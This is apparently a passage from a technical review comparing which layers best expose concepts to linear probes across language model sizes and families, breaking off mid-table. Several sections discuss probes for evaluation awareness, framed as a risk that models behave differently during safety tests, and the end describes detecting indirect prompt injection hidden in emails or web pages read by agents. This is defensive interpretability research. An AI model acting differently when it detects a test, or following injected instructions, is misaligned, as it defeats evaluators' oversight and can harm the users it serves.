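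Choosing the layer nearest 70% of the depth would give layers 17, 20, 25, 20, 34, 45 and 56. The first six are within three layers of the best one for their model, but the last, for the 72B model, is eight layers too early. Other simple rules do worse. No fixed layer number could work, because the best layers range from 16 to 64. A fixed distance from the output also fits poorly, because the best layer is 8 to 10 layers from the output in the four smallest models but 16 to 19 in the three largest.

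The last layer's disadvantage shrinks from 0.084 on the 0.5B model to 0.018 on the 72B model, but the error shrinks by a similar proportion. With a million labels, the last-token probe had an error of about 0.26 on the 0.5B model and 0.06 on the 72B model, so the disadvantage is around 30% of the error at both sizes. The comparison is rough because the sweep used 100,000 labels, but it suggests that the error curve has a similar shape in small and large models, and that the choice of layer may still matter in large ones.

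### Is there a drift in the seven points?

The 72B model has the latest peak of the seven, so perhaps the best layer moves later as models grow. Spearman's rank correlation is a simple way to check. Rank the seven models by size and again by relative depth, and let d be the difference between a model's two ranks. The squared differences add up to 24, so

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 24) / (7 × 48) ≈ 0.57

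A correlation of 1 would mean that the best layer was relatively later in every larger model, and 0 would mean no consistent order. With only seven models, 0.57 is weak evidence of a trend. If we shuffled the seven depths at random, we would get a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about one time in five. The correlation would have to reach 0.79 to pass the usual 5% threshold. Without the 72B model, it falls to 0.31.

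The sweep is compatible with no drift, but it is too weak to rule out a drift large enough to matter in practice. A straight line fitted to the seven points rises by about 1.2 percentage points each time the model doubles in size, with a standard error of 0.9. From 0.5B to 72B, that adds up to 9 points, or about seven layers in an 80-layer model. The sweep doesn't support the idea that the best layer moves earlier as models grow, at least for truth in these models.

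Wu and Wei give the best layers without a margin of error, and the best layer of a deep model is easy to misplace by a few layers. In the 0.5B model, the error rises by 0.084 over the eight layers after the best one, an average of about 0.01 per layer. In the 72B model, it rises by 0.018 over 16 layers, an average of about 0.001 per layer. If the error changes as slowly before the best layer as after it, small changes in the data could move the 72B model's best layer from 80% of depth to about 75%, in line with the 3B model.

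### What the sweep leaves open

The sweep covers one model family and one concept, so it can show that the best layer's share of depth is steady across sizes, but not that the share is the same for other families or concepts. Even for truth, 70% is later than earlier results. Marks and Tegmark read truth at 38% of the depth of Llama-2-13B, and Jin and colleagues found that varied factual claims were most readable at about half the depth of the same model.

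One likely reason for the difference is that Wu and Wei read a later token. They put each statement into a chat format and read the last token of the prompt, which for Qwen2.5 is a line break after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Marks and Tegmark read the full stop at the end of the statement. The line break comes several tokens after the statement, so attention has to carry the information there, which probably takes extra layers. This delay would affect all seven model sizes, so it doesn't undermine the finding that the best layer sits at a steady share of depth. But the 70% figure may not hold for other ways of reading truth.

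A more serious gap is that the dataset has no negated statements. In Llama-2-13B, the early layers seem to represent whether two things are associated, and only later layers represent whether the statement about them is true. The Army and Marine Corps statements can't separate the two, because the answer associated with the person is always the true one. So the peaks may partly reflect where the model best recalls an association. For the steady-share view, this changes the name of the concept but not the depth of the peaks.

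### Nine models from three families

Odonnat and colleagues ran a broader test with less detail on each model. They probed nine models between 1B and 12B parameters, three each from Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3. They scored each layer by its average accuracy over 24 text-classification tasks spanning 31 languages. The best layer was at around 70% of the depth in the Qwen3 models and near 50% in the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models.

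These depths come from probes on the output of a normalisation step inside each layer, not on the residual stream at the end of the layer. The step rescales each token's vector after attention has added its update to the stream and before the feed-forward part uses it. Odonnat and colleagues found that probes usually did best on this output, averaged over the tokens of the text. Because the output is a rescaled copy of the residual stream, the depths are probably a fair guide to where the stream is most readable. At 60% of the depth, the stream at the end of the layer also beat the last layer in eight of the nine models.

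The 20-point gap between families amounts to about six layers in a 32-layer model. Model size can't explain it, since Qwen3 and Llama 3 both include an 8B model, and the difference in how researchers count layers accounts for only a few points. The same researchers used the same tasks, probes and scoring for all nine models, so the method can't explain it either. Something about how the families were built or trained must shift the peak, but it isn't clear what.

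Odonnat and colleagues emphasise that the best depths all fall between 50% and 70%, and they use the midpoint as a fixed rule for choosing a layer. But that band covers a fifth of the model and includes most of the results for truth, so it isn't strong evidence of a single steady share. The nine models better support a share that is steady within each model family. Qwen2.5 in Wu and Wei's sweep and Qwen3 in Odonnat and colleagues' study both come out at about 70%, even though the first result is for truth at the last token and the second is for 24 tasks averaged over all tokens. This may be a coincidence, but we would expect it if the share depended on how a developer builds its models.

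Averaging over 24 tasks could also make the peaks look steadier than they are. If one task peaks at 40% of the depth and another at 80%, the average of their curves may well peak near 60% in every model, even if the two peaks move in opposite directions as models grow. The average is the right measure for choosing one layer for many tasks, but it is a poor guide to any one concept.

Odonnat and colleagues also probed 15 vision models and found that the best place to probe was most often in the last layer, so not every transformer has a peak partway through. Such a peak seems to be a feature of language models, or at least of models trained to predict the next token and then probed for something else.

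### Matching layers by their nearest neighbours

The evidence so far comes from looking for a peak, which depends on the concept. Another way to test whether models go through the same stages needs no concept or probe. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 open models with 1B to 70B parameters from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute.

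Their method runs a fixed set of 2,048 texts, mostly news articles from the web, through a model. At the end of each layer, it saves the activation vector at the last token of each text. It then finds each text's ten nearest neighbours at that layer, meaning the other texts whose vectors point in the most similar direction.

Two models may have vectors of different lengths, and their individual dimensions don't correspond, so we can't compare the activations directly. But we can compare the neighbours, because both models processed the same texts. If layer A in one model and layer B in another give a text seven neighbours in common, they agree on 70% for that text. The similarity of the two layers is the average over all the texts:

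similarity(A, B) = (1 / (10 × 2,048)) × Σ (number of neighbours that text x has in common under A and B)

If the neighbours were random, two layers would agree on only about 0.5% of them. Wolfram and Schein calculated the similarity between every layer of one model and every layer of the other, which gives a table with one row per layer of the first model and one column per layer of the second. If layers at similar depths do similar things, the high values should run along the diagonal, from the first layers of both models to the last.

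One of their examples is an article about ice climbing. Layer 10 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B agreed on seven of its ten nearest neighbours. Many of these texts ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, and the researchers suggest that the two layers may have grouped the texts by this feature. At layer 30 of the Llama model, none of the original ten neighbours remained, but six of the new ones matched those at layer 40 of the Gemma model.

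The same diagonal pattern appeared across the 24 models. Each layer of one model was most similar to a layer at close to the same relative depth in the other. Wolfram and Schein conclude that models go through a similar sequence of representations, "stretched and squeezed to fit into different architectures". This is the best available explanation for why a steady share might hold. The pattern also held when they used a different number of neighbours, even just one, and it appeared on film reviews as well as news.

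### How strict the match is

Wolfram and Schein tested each pair of models by comparing the average similarity near the diagonal with the average elsewhere. An ordinary t-test gave a p-value of at most 8 × 10⁻⁷ for every pair, but it assumes that the entries in the table are independent, and entries for neighbouring layers clearly are not. They also compared each table with scrambled versions of itself, made by resampling blocks of five by five entries, which keeps the similarity between neighbouring layers but removes the diagonal. The largest p-value was 0.0048, so the diagonal was still significant for every pair.

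But "near the diagonal" is a loose criterion when two models have very different numbers of layers. If the longer model has n layers and the shorter one m, layer j of the shorter model counts as matching every layer from j to j + n − m of the longer one. For example, Mistral-7B has 32 layers and Llama-3.1-70B has 80, so layer 10 of Mistral-7B matches any layer of the larger model from 10 to 58, or 12.5% to 72.5% of its depth. About 61% of the layer pairs in the table count as near the diagonal. The test shows that the stages come in the same order in both models, but it would give the same result if they sat at quite different shares of the depth.

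The ice-climbing example shows how loosely relative depth can match across models. Layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, is at 48% of the depth, while layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B is at 31%. Both layers are 22 layers from the output, however. One text is not enough to establish a general pattern, but the 17-point gap is nearly as large as the gap between families in Odonnat and colleagues' results.

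### From neighbours to probes

If a text has the same ten nearest neighbours at two layers, a classifier that labels it by a vote among those neighbours will give the same result at both layers, whatever the label is. If the layers share seven of the ten, the vote will usually come out the same. So a property that neighbours usually share, such as whether a text ends with a Twitter link, should be about equally easy to read this way at matching layers of two models.

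A linear probe can find a direction that accounts for very little of the variation between texts, and truth is often encoded in such a direction. If the truth direction were deleted from a layer where it accounts for 1% of the variation, the nearest neighbours of most texts would hardly change. The layer would still match its counterpart in another model, but a linear probe for truth would fail. Two layers can therefore have similar nearest neighbours and still differ in how readable a concept is.

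Comparing nearest neighbours also can't locate a peak. Wolfram and Schein found that matching layers were about equally similar at every depth. Their result makes it plausible that if truth is most readable at 70% depth in one model, it is most readable at a similar stage in another, but we still need probes to check.

The match also depends on the texts. When Wolfram and Schein gave one model English passages from books and the other model the German translations, layers at the same relative depth matched only weakly, though the middle layers of one model still resembled the middle layers of the other more than its early or late layers. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B matched at all depths on web text, but much less well in the later layers on prompts that test whether a model follows instructions. A steady share of depth measured on news articles may therefore not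 carry over to the prompts a safety monitor has to handle.

The early layers are the biggest problem for the steady-share view. In the comparison between Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, they line up almost one to one, so layer 10 of one model corresponds to about layer 10 of the other. The many middle layers of the larger model then correspond to just a few in the smaller one, and the late layers all resemble one another. Wolfram and Schein report that this pattern is typical, with the first 15 to 20 layers generally matching one to one. They suggest that every model needs about the same number of layers to parse its input, regardless of size.

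If that is right, not all stages lengthen in proportion to a model's depth. Layer 15 is at 47% of the depth in Mistral-7B but only 19% in Llama-3.1-70B. A concept that becomes readable during this early phase would stay at the same layer number as models get deeper, so its share of the depth would fall. A concept that peaks at 70%, as truth does in Qwen2.5, would be well past this phase in all but the smallest models, and its share could stay much steadier.

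## The view that the best layer moves as models grow

If early parsing took a fixed number of layers, some concepts would be most readable at a smaller fraction of the depth in deeper models. Several researchers report that the best layer moves as models grow, but in different directions. It seems to move towards the input for evaluation awareness (a model's ability to tell a test from real use) and towards the output for hallucinations (wrong or made-up answers).

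### Earlier in larger models

Manek studied evaluation awareness because a model that recognises a test could behave differently during it, which would make safety tests hard to interpret. He probed 11 open models: six sizes of Qwen2.5 from 0.5B to 32B parameters, three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and two of Meta's Llama 3.2.

Manek built a difference-of-means probe from 203 pairs of synthetic prompts. One prompt asks the model whether it is aware of being evaluated, with "yes" and "no" as options A and B. The two versions in a pair end in contrasting answers, one labelled as evaluation and the other as deployment (real use). At each layer, he took the difference between the two labels' mean activations at the answer token and scaled it to length 1.

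He tested these directions on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark of what models know about their own circumstances. Half of the prompts come from evaluation contexts and half from deployment. A prompt's score at a given layer is the average over its tokens:

s(x) = (1/T) × Σ w·h(t)

Here w is the probe direction, h(t) is the activation at token t, and T is the number of tokens, excluding the marker that opens the text. The score uses all of these tokens, although the direction was computed from only one token per prompt. Manek then calculated the AUROC of the 400 scores at every layer and recorded the depth at which it peaked. The layer numbers in the table are that depth multiplied by the model's layer count, rounded to the nearest whole number.

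| Model | Layers | Peak depth | Peak layer | Peak AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 0.33 | 8 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 0.96 | 27 | 0.791 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 0.97 | 35 | 0.792 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0.56 | 16 | 0.690 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 0.021 | 1 | 0.754 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 0.031 | 2 | 0.730 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 0.885 | 23 | 0.756 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 0.976 | 41 | 0.660 |
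| Gemma-2-27B | 46 | 0.304 | 14 | 0.586 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 0.375 | 6 | 0.873 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 0.43 | 12 | 0.694 |

Manek describes this as a systematic shift from late layers in smaller models to early layers in larger ones, in both Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. The smallest Qwen model doesn't fit this pattern, and he suggests the late peak develops only as models grow from 0.5B to 1.5B. Both Llama models peak in the middle, so he treats them as a contrast and draws no conclusion about size from them.

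He tentatively suggests that smaller models detect tests through local, surface-level cues, which become linearly separable only after a lot of processing. Larger models might represent the distinction early and more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt. If so, making test prompts more demanding may do little to disguise them, because the model has this information before it starts working on the task. He concludes that evaluators should pay more attention to how realistic their prompts look.

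Manek notes that the Qwen peaks move to the first layers somewhere between 7B and 14B, but that he tested no model in that range. All the scores come from one part of one benchmark. He tested nothing above 32B, so the shift might continue, stop or reverse in larger models. A late peak could also mean that the information exists in earlier layers in a form that a linear probe can't read.

The 14B model doesn't fit this explanation well. It peaks at the token embeddings (layer 1 in Manek's numbering), where the averaged score depends only on which tokens the prompt contains, so the best score in one of the larger models comes from a surface cue. The models' behaviour doesn't settle the question either. When Manek asked them directly whether each prompt came from a test, the 7B, 14B and 32B Qwen models were right 59% to 62% of the time, while the 1.5B and 3B models were slightly below chance.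 Gemma 2 showed the reverse, with the 2B model, which peaks late, right 77% of the time and the 27B model 51%.

The evidence for a trend is also thin. Across the six Qwen models, the rank correlation between model size and the depth of the best layer is −0.54, and shuffling the depths at random would give a correlation at least this strong about three times in ten. An abrupt change fits better than a gradual drift, since the two largest models have the two earliest best layers. This would happen by chance only one time in 15. In Gemma 2, the shift depends on the 27B model, whose best AUROC was 0.586, where 0.5 is chance.

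Wu and Wei found that truth was most readable between 64% and 75% of the depth in the same six sizes of Qwen2.5. If the 14B model organised all its layers differently from the 3B model, the best layer for truth should have moved too. So any shift that Manek found is probably specific to evaluation awareness, or to his way of reading it, rather than general to Qwen2.5 models.

### Do the early peaks replicate?

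Manek was responding to Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), who used the same 203 pairs and the same benchmark on 15 models from 0.27B to 70B parameters. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, they argued that evaluation awareness grows with model size as a power law, and that the best layers are in the early-to-middle part of the network. Two large models stood out by peaking very early, Qwen2.5-32B at layer 2, as Manek also found, and Gemma-3-27B at layer 3.

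Chaudhary and colleagues treated these early peaks as anomalies. They left the Qwen models out of their main analysis, partly because earlier work suggested that Qwen had seen benchmark data during training. Manek checked for this by giving each model the first 60% of a benchmark question and comparing its continuation with the real one. The overlap was low for all 11 models. Each model also assigned lower probability to the benchmark text than to similar text from elsewhere in the dataset, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if it had memorised the questions.

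The very early peak in Qwen2.5-32B has now been found twice, though both times with the same probe data and the same test. But Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model Chaudhary and colleagues tested, isn't among the outliers they name, which suggests that size alone doesn't push the peak into the first few layers.

Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found no clear trend with size in a larger comparison, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. They applied the same kind of probe to 35 models and tested it on part of the same benchmark. The median best layer was at 46% of the depth, with a range from 3% to 100%. Four of the models are also in Manek's table. For the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, the best layers were 22, 6 and 12, each within two layers of Manek's. For Gemma-2-9B, their best layer was 4 and Manek's was 41.

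The Qwen3 models in this comparison show how easily the peak moves. These models can reason at length before answering, and users can turn this off. Nayan and colleagues probed each size both ways:

| Model | Highest layer number | Best layer, reasoning off | Best layer, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27 | 14 | 14 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27 | 10 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35 | 4 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35 | 20 | 4 |
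| Qwen3-14B | 39 | 33 | 6 |

With reasoning off, the best layer moves later as models grow from 4B upwards, but with reasoning on, it is in the first six layers for every model above 0.6B. The 14B model's best layers in the two settings are 27 layers apart, although the weights are the same and the peak AUROC differs by only 0.012. A trend based on only one setting could easily be in the wrong direction.

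The results for Gemma 3 are also mixed. In the base models, the best layer moves from 64% of the depth at 1B to 97% at 4B and 98% at 12B. In the instruction-tuned versions, it moves from 44% to 39% to 34%. Those percentages correspond to layers 11, 13 and 16, so the layer number rises, but more slowly than the number of layers. This roughly fits the idea of a parsing phase with a fixed length, but such a phase can't explain why the peak moves from layer 35 to layer 1 in Manek's result.

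Jin and colleagues reported that accuracy levels off at earlier layers in larger models, but this applies only to tasks where accuracy climbs steeply with depth. On tasks where it changes little, models of every size levelled off early. Even if the claim is right, the best layer need not move, since accuracy can level off sooner and still peak at the same layer.

### Later in larger models

Most of the evidence that the best layer moves towards the output comes from probes that predict whether a model will answer a question wrongly. *Detection Without Correction* tested seven models on 500 general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset and marked each answer right or wrong. A probe at every layer was trained to predict the mark from the activations at the end of the question, before the model began its answer. Each probe was a logistic regression on activations compressed to keep 95%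 of their variance.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Best layer, as a share of depth | AUROC before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117M | 12 | 9% | 0.619 |
| Pythia-160M | 160M | 12 | 45% | 0.481 |
| Pythia-410M | 410M | 24 | 0% | 0.631 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4B | 24 | 47% | 0.663 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 48 | 59% | 0.658 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9B | 32 | 25% | 0.603 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 28 | 85% | 0.630 |

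The researchers write that the best layer "varies systematically with scale and architecture". They say small models peak very early, mid-sized ones in the middle or somewhat deeper, and Qwen2.5-7B late. They think instruction tuning may explain Qwen2.5-7B's late peak, since it was the only instruction-tuned model of the seven. They call the results for Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-410M anomalous.

The rank correlation between model size and the depth of the best layer is 0.64 across the seven models, and random shuffling would produce a correlation at least that high about one time in seven. Without Qwen2.5-7B, it falls to 0.43. The four Pythia models are a fairer test because they share an architecture and training text, and their correlation is exactly zero. From the smallest model to the largest, their best layers are at 45%, 0%, 47% and 25% depth. The 45% figure means little because the probe's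 AUROC was 0.481, which is worse than guessing.

Size alone can't easily explain why one of the two 7B models peaks at 25% and the other at 85%. The models differ in architecture, training text and instruction tuning, and the researchers say they can't tell which of these matters. They also warn against extrapolating from one large model to another.

The labels also change with the model. GPT-2 Small and Qwen2.5-7B often get different questions wrong, because the share of right answers ranged from 9% for the weakest model to 61% for the strongest. In Pythia-160M, the probe had only about 45 right answers to learn from. Truth probes avoid the change in labels, because whether a statement is true doesn't depend on the model.

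Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, also report a later peak in a larger model. They trained probes on three versions of GPT-2 to recognise whether a synthetic prompt asked for sentiment, arithmetic or a factual answer. The probes were most accurate in the final layers of the largest version, at close to 90%, and around layers 5 and 6 of the smallest, distilgpt2. Raja and Vats call these middle layers, but distilgpt2 has only six layers, so the peak is near the end in both models and there is little sign of a shift.

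### Counting from the output

*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) contains the most specific proposal for the later shift. The paper is mainly about a method that adds a few trained vectors to the model's input to make hallucinations easier to detect, but Mrykhin and Malykh also compared layers in three sizes of Qwen3. They used TriviaQA, math word problems from GSM8K, and medical multiple-choice questions from MedQA. They read the activations before the model answered and at the second-to-last token, after the answer. The table gives the median best layer over the three datasets.

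| Model | Layers | Before the answer | After the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | Layer 19 (0.68), 9 from the end | Layer 19 (0.68), 9 from the end |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | Layer 25 (0.69), 11 from the end | Layer 25 (0.69), 11 from the end |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | Layer 53 (0.83), 11 from the end | Layer 57 (0.89), 7 from the end |

Mrykhin and Malykh conclude that the best layer's distance from the final layer is more stable than its relative depth. In their models, the distance stays between 7 and 11 layers, while the relative depth rises from 0.68 to 0.89.

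The evidence that the best layer moves as models grow comes entirely from the 32B model. The best layer in the 0.6B model was 19. If the best layer stayed at the same fraction of a model's depth, it would be about layer 24 in the 8B model and layer 43 in the 32B model. If it stayed at the same distance from the output, it would be layer 27 in the 8B model and layer 55 in the 32B model. The actual best layer in the 8B model was 25, slightly closer to the same-fraction prediction. In the 32B model, the best layers were 53 and 57, clearly closer to the fixed-distance prediction.

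The distance also changes with the dataset. After the answer, the median best layer over the three models was 15 layers from the end for TriviaQA, 9 for GSM8K and 3 for MedQA. The distance varies more across these datasets than across the three model sizes, so a fixed distance would have to be set separately for each kind of question. One of the nine results behind these medians is close to noise, since the linear probe on Qwen3-0.6B had an AUROC of 0.514 on MedQA.

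The result for the 8B model agrees with the 70% that Odonnat and colleagues found for Qwen3, but they tested nothing above 12B, so they couldn't have seen a late peak in a 32B model. Wu and Wei tested larger models, and the layers where they found truth most linearly readable in Qwen2.5 are not a fixed distance from the output.

### What each account predicts for a larger model

The accounts predict similar best layers for small models and very different ones for large models. The table applies each account to models with 28, 64 and 120 layers. The 120-layer model is hypothetical, and its column extrapolates each pattern.

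| Account | 28 layers | 64 layers | 120 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady share (70%, as for truth in Qwen2.5) | 20 | 45 | 84 |
| Fixed distance from the output (9 layers) | 19 | 55 | 111 |
| Later share in larger models (hallucination in Qwen3, after the answer) | 19 | 57 | 107 or later |
| Earlier share in larger models (evaluation awareness in Qwen2.5) | 27 at 1.5B, 16 at 7B | 2 | First few layers |

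At 28 layers, the first three accounts predict best layers within one layer of each other, so they can't be distinguished using small models. At 120 layers, the steady-share account predicts a peak more than 20 layers away from where the other two put it, near the output. Those two predictions are still almost the same, so distinguishing them requires models with the same number of layers but different numbers of parameters. Such models should share a best layer if it depends on distance from the output, but the model with more parameters should have a later peak if size itself pushes the peak later.

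Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B differ in size but both have 28 layers. Their best layers for truth are adjacent, but their best layers for evaluation awareness are 27 and 16, a gap neither account predicts. The hallucination probes include two more pairs with equal layer counts. GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, with 12 layers each, peak at 9% and 45% depth, though neither probe worked well. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, with 24 layers each, peak at 0% and 47% depth.

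The shifts toward earlier and later layers could both be real, because they come from different concepts. Qwen2.5-7B is the only model with results for all three kinds of probe. Its best layer is at 56% of the depth for evaluation awareness, 68% for truth and 85% for hallucination, a spread of about eight of its 28 layers.

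## The view that the best layer depends on the concept and the task

Three concepts are most linearly readable at three different depths in Qwen2.5-7B, so there may be no general rule, and each concept may have its own best layer in each model. If so, knowing the best layer for a truth probe wouldn't help anyone place a toxicity probe, or even a truth probe in another model.

The argument against a rule like "probe at 70% of the depth" has four steps:

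1. The rule carries over only if the layer it picks works well for every concept and model that people use it on.
2. Within one model, probes for different concepts score highest at different depths.
3. Across models, probes for the same concept score highest at different depths.
4. These differences matter, because a layer that is best for one concept or model is clearly worse for another.

There is plenty of evidence that the layer where a concept is most linearly readable differs between concepts and between models, but it is less clear that the differences matter. A single relative depth could work for all of them if readability changes little around each peak, but not if it falls off steeply.

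### Curves that are nearly flat

Sadeghi and Becker did most of their work at a single layer, chosen in advance, at about 44% of the depth. To check this choice, they repeated their measurements at ten depths, from one eighth to seven eighths of the way through the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

One of their three concepts was "unknown", meaning that the model can't answer a question correctly. They took 4,000 factual questions, such as who directed a particular film, from a dataset called PopQA and gave each model six attempts at each one. The first attempt always used the most likely next word, and the other five used random sampling. A question counted as unknown if all six attempts failed. The probe read the last token of the prompt, before the model had begun to answer.

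At each depth, they split the questions in half and fitted six directions on one half, ranging from the plain difference of means to a strongly tilted version. They picked the best direction using only that half, scored it on the other, and then swapped the halves. The table compares the results with those for truth, which they tested on true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

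| Depth | Unknown, Llama | Unknown, Qwen | Unknown, Gemma | Truth, Llama | Truth, Qwen | Truth, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 0.782 | 0.764 | 0.650 | 0.886 | 0.874 | 0.821 |
| 25% | 0.888 | 0.918 | 0.885 | 0.931 | 0.916 | 0.894 |
| 38% | 0.911 | 0.942 | 0.929 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.947 |
| 44% | 0.915 | 0.945 | 0.933 | 0.960 | 0.961 | 0.968 |
| 50% | 0.918 | 0.947 | 0.937 | 0.959 | 0.966 | 0.971 |
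| 63% | 0.919 | 0.948 | 0.928 | 0.948 | 0.961 | 0.959 |
| 75% | 0.917 | 0.941 | 0.925 | 0.939 | 0.955 | 0.953 |
| 88% | 0.921 | 0.943 | 0.915 | 0.937 | 0.945 | 0.949 |

From 38% of the depth onwards, the AUROC for "unknown" stays within 0.01 of its maximum in Llama and Qwen, and within 0.03 in Gemma. The peaks are far apart, at 88% of the depth in Llama, 56% in Qwen and 50% in Gemma, but the layer at 44% scored at most 0.006 below the best one in all three. The peak locations alone are therefore a misleading measure of how much the best layer varies between models.

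The 95% interval for that layer also overlaps the interval for the best layer in every model. This test is lenient, because both layers were evaluated on the same questions and a paired comparison would detect smaller differences, but the loss of 0.006 is still small.

A plateau this broad is consistent with the best layer sitting at the same relative depth in models of different sizes, but it can't confirm that. In a 32-layer model, the plateau includes the layers chosen by the 70% rule and by a fixed distance from the output, as well as the layer at 44% of depth. The result rules out only roughly the first quarter of the network as the location of the best layer.

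It also weakens the evidence that the best layer moves later in larger models. Mrykhin and Malykh probed for hallucination, a closely related property, and their best layer before the answer was 14 percentage points deeper in Qwen3-32B than in Qwen3-8B. If the curves for their probes are as flat as the ones for "unknown", a shift of that size could be noise.

The truth curves are less flat. In all three models, the AUROC peaks at 44% or 50% of the depth and is about 0.02 lower at 88%. Because the scores are so high, this small drop makes the error (1 − AUROC) 58% to 76% larger at the later layer. Truth also peaks earlier here than the roughly 70% of depth that Wu and Wei found in Qwen2.5, so even for a concept with the same name, the best relative depth changes when the texts and the readout change.

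Steering is much more sensitive to the layer than reading is. Sadeghi and Becker also added the difference of means to the activations at each depth, at a strength that kept the side effect on unrelated text small. In Llama, steering towards truth worked best at layer 10, where it raised the model's preference for the true answer by 0.455. At layer 28 the increase was only 0.011, although a truth probe there still had an AUROC of 0.937. Steering towards positive sentiment was strongest at layer 28 and only about a quarter as strong at layer 10. A single layer can be used to read both concepts, but not to steer both at full strength.

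### Different targets in one model

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared several targets in Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers. The benchmark has 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after the model's training data ends. The model answered each question, then in a separate call labelled its own answer as correct, wrong or a refusal. A stronger model with web search agreed with 87% of these labels.

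For each target, Kazei trained a logistic regression at every layer on the activations at the question's last token. He also trained baselines on only the question's text and category, to measure how much the activations add. The table shows the best layer and the range of layers whose accuracy is within one standard deviation of the best, with the standard deviation taken across five splits of the data.

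| What the probe predicts | Questions | Best layer | Range | Accuracy | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event is after the cutoff | 784 | 13 | 10–20 | 0.982 | 0.952 |
| Answer is correct | 784 | 18 | 10–28 | 0.824 | 0.800 |
| Answer is correct (before the cutoff only) | 296 | 18 | 9–28 | 0.848 | 0.818 |
| Answer is correct (obscure facts only) | 153 | 7 | 1–28 | 0.805 | 0.830 |
| Model refuses instead of answering wrongly | 549 | 28 | 16–28 | 0.894 | 0.820 |
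| Model refuses instead of answering wrongly (after the cutoff only) | 393 | 28 | 20–28 | 0.870 | 0.774 |

Accuracy for the cutoff rises in the early layers and stays high, accuracy for correctness peaks in the middle layers, and accuracy for refusal rises until the last layer. Kazei warns against drawing conclusions from the peak at layer 7 for obscure facts, since every layer is within the range.

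A plausible reason for the differences is that some targets are closer to the input and others to the output. Nearly every question about an event after the cutoff names a year, so a classifier that sees only the text gets 95% right. Refusals nearly always open with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". When Kazei converted the refusal probe's direction into scores for each possible next word, the ten highest were all versions of "as". So the probe mostly predicts the word that the model is about to write, which should be easiest to read at the last layer.

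Kazei found the refusal peak at the last layer in Llama-3.2-3B (layer 28 of 28), but at layer 19 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B. The correctness results deserve less weight, because the probes beat the best baseline by at most 3 percentage points and did worse than it on obscure facts. The probes' best layers may be where a question's difficulty is easiest to read, rather than whether the model knows the answer.

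The best layer also depends on the questions, even when the label stays the same. The best layer for Mrykhin and Malykh's hallucination probes was later for medical questions than for general-knowledge ones.

*Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models* (Bouwens, ICML 2026) covers the largest set of targets, 16 kinds of task. Bouwens trained 128 probes, one for each layer of four instruction-tuned models, to recognise which kind a prompt contains. Some kinds, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning, were readable at earlier layers than others in all four models. This is some evidence against the idea that abstract concepts need deeper layers, but prompts about logic probably contain telltale words, which a probe could detect even if the model has not started to reason.

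Bouwens sorts the categories only into early, middle and late, and declines to rank exact layers. The study used only 215 prompts, about 13 per category. With 16 categories, the comparison of two models' rankings had an 80% chance of detecting agreement only if the rank correlation was about 0.65 or higher.

The rankings also depend on how the activations are prepared. By default, Bouwens rescaled each dimension of the activations to the same mean and spread. For the same models and prompts, the default ranking of categories had a rank correlation of only 0.287 with the ranking from raw activations, and 0.101 with the ranking from activation vectors scaled to length 1. With 16 items, a correlation has to reach about 0.50 to pass the usual 5% threshold. This makes it harder to show that concepts have their own layers, since the order has to hold under a routine change in method before it can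 count as a property of the model.

### The same label in different models

The best layer might differ between concepts, yet each concept's best layer might sit at the same relative depth in every model. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this depth stays the same for one target in eight open models, from Qwen3.5-2B to Kimi-K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

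They probed for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. They ran the agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, and recorded the activations each time an agent was about to respond. They labelled the activations positive if the latest email, page or other tool result contained an attack, whether or not the agent followed it. They trained a linear probe at every layer and tested it on attacks, tasks and agent instructions all absent from the training data.

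The best probes had an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979, but the best layers were in very different places:

| Model | Best layer | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7 of 24 | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 of 32 | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18 of 64 | 28% |
| GLM-5.2 (753B) | 38 of 78 | 49% |

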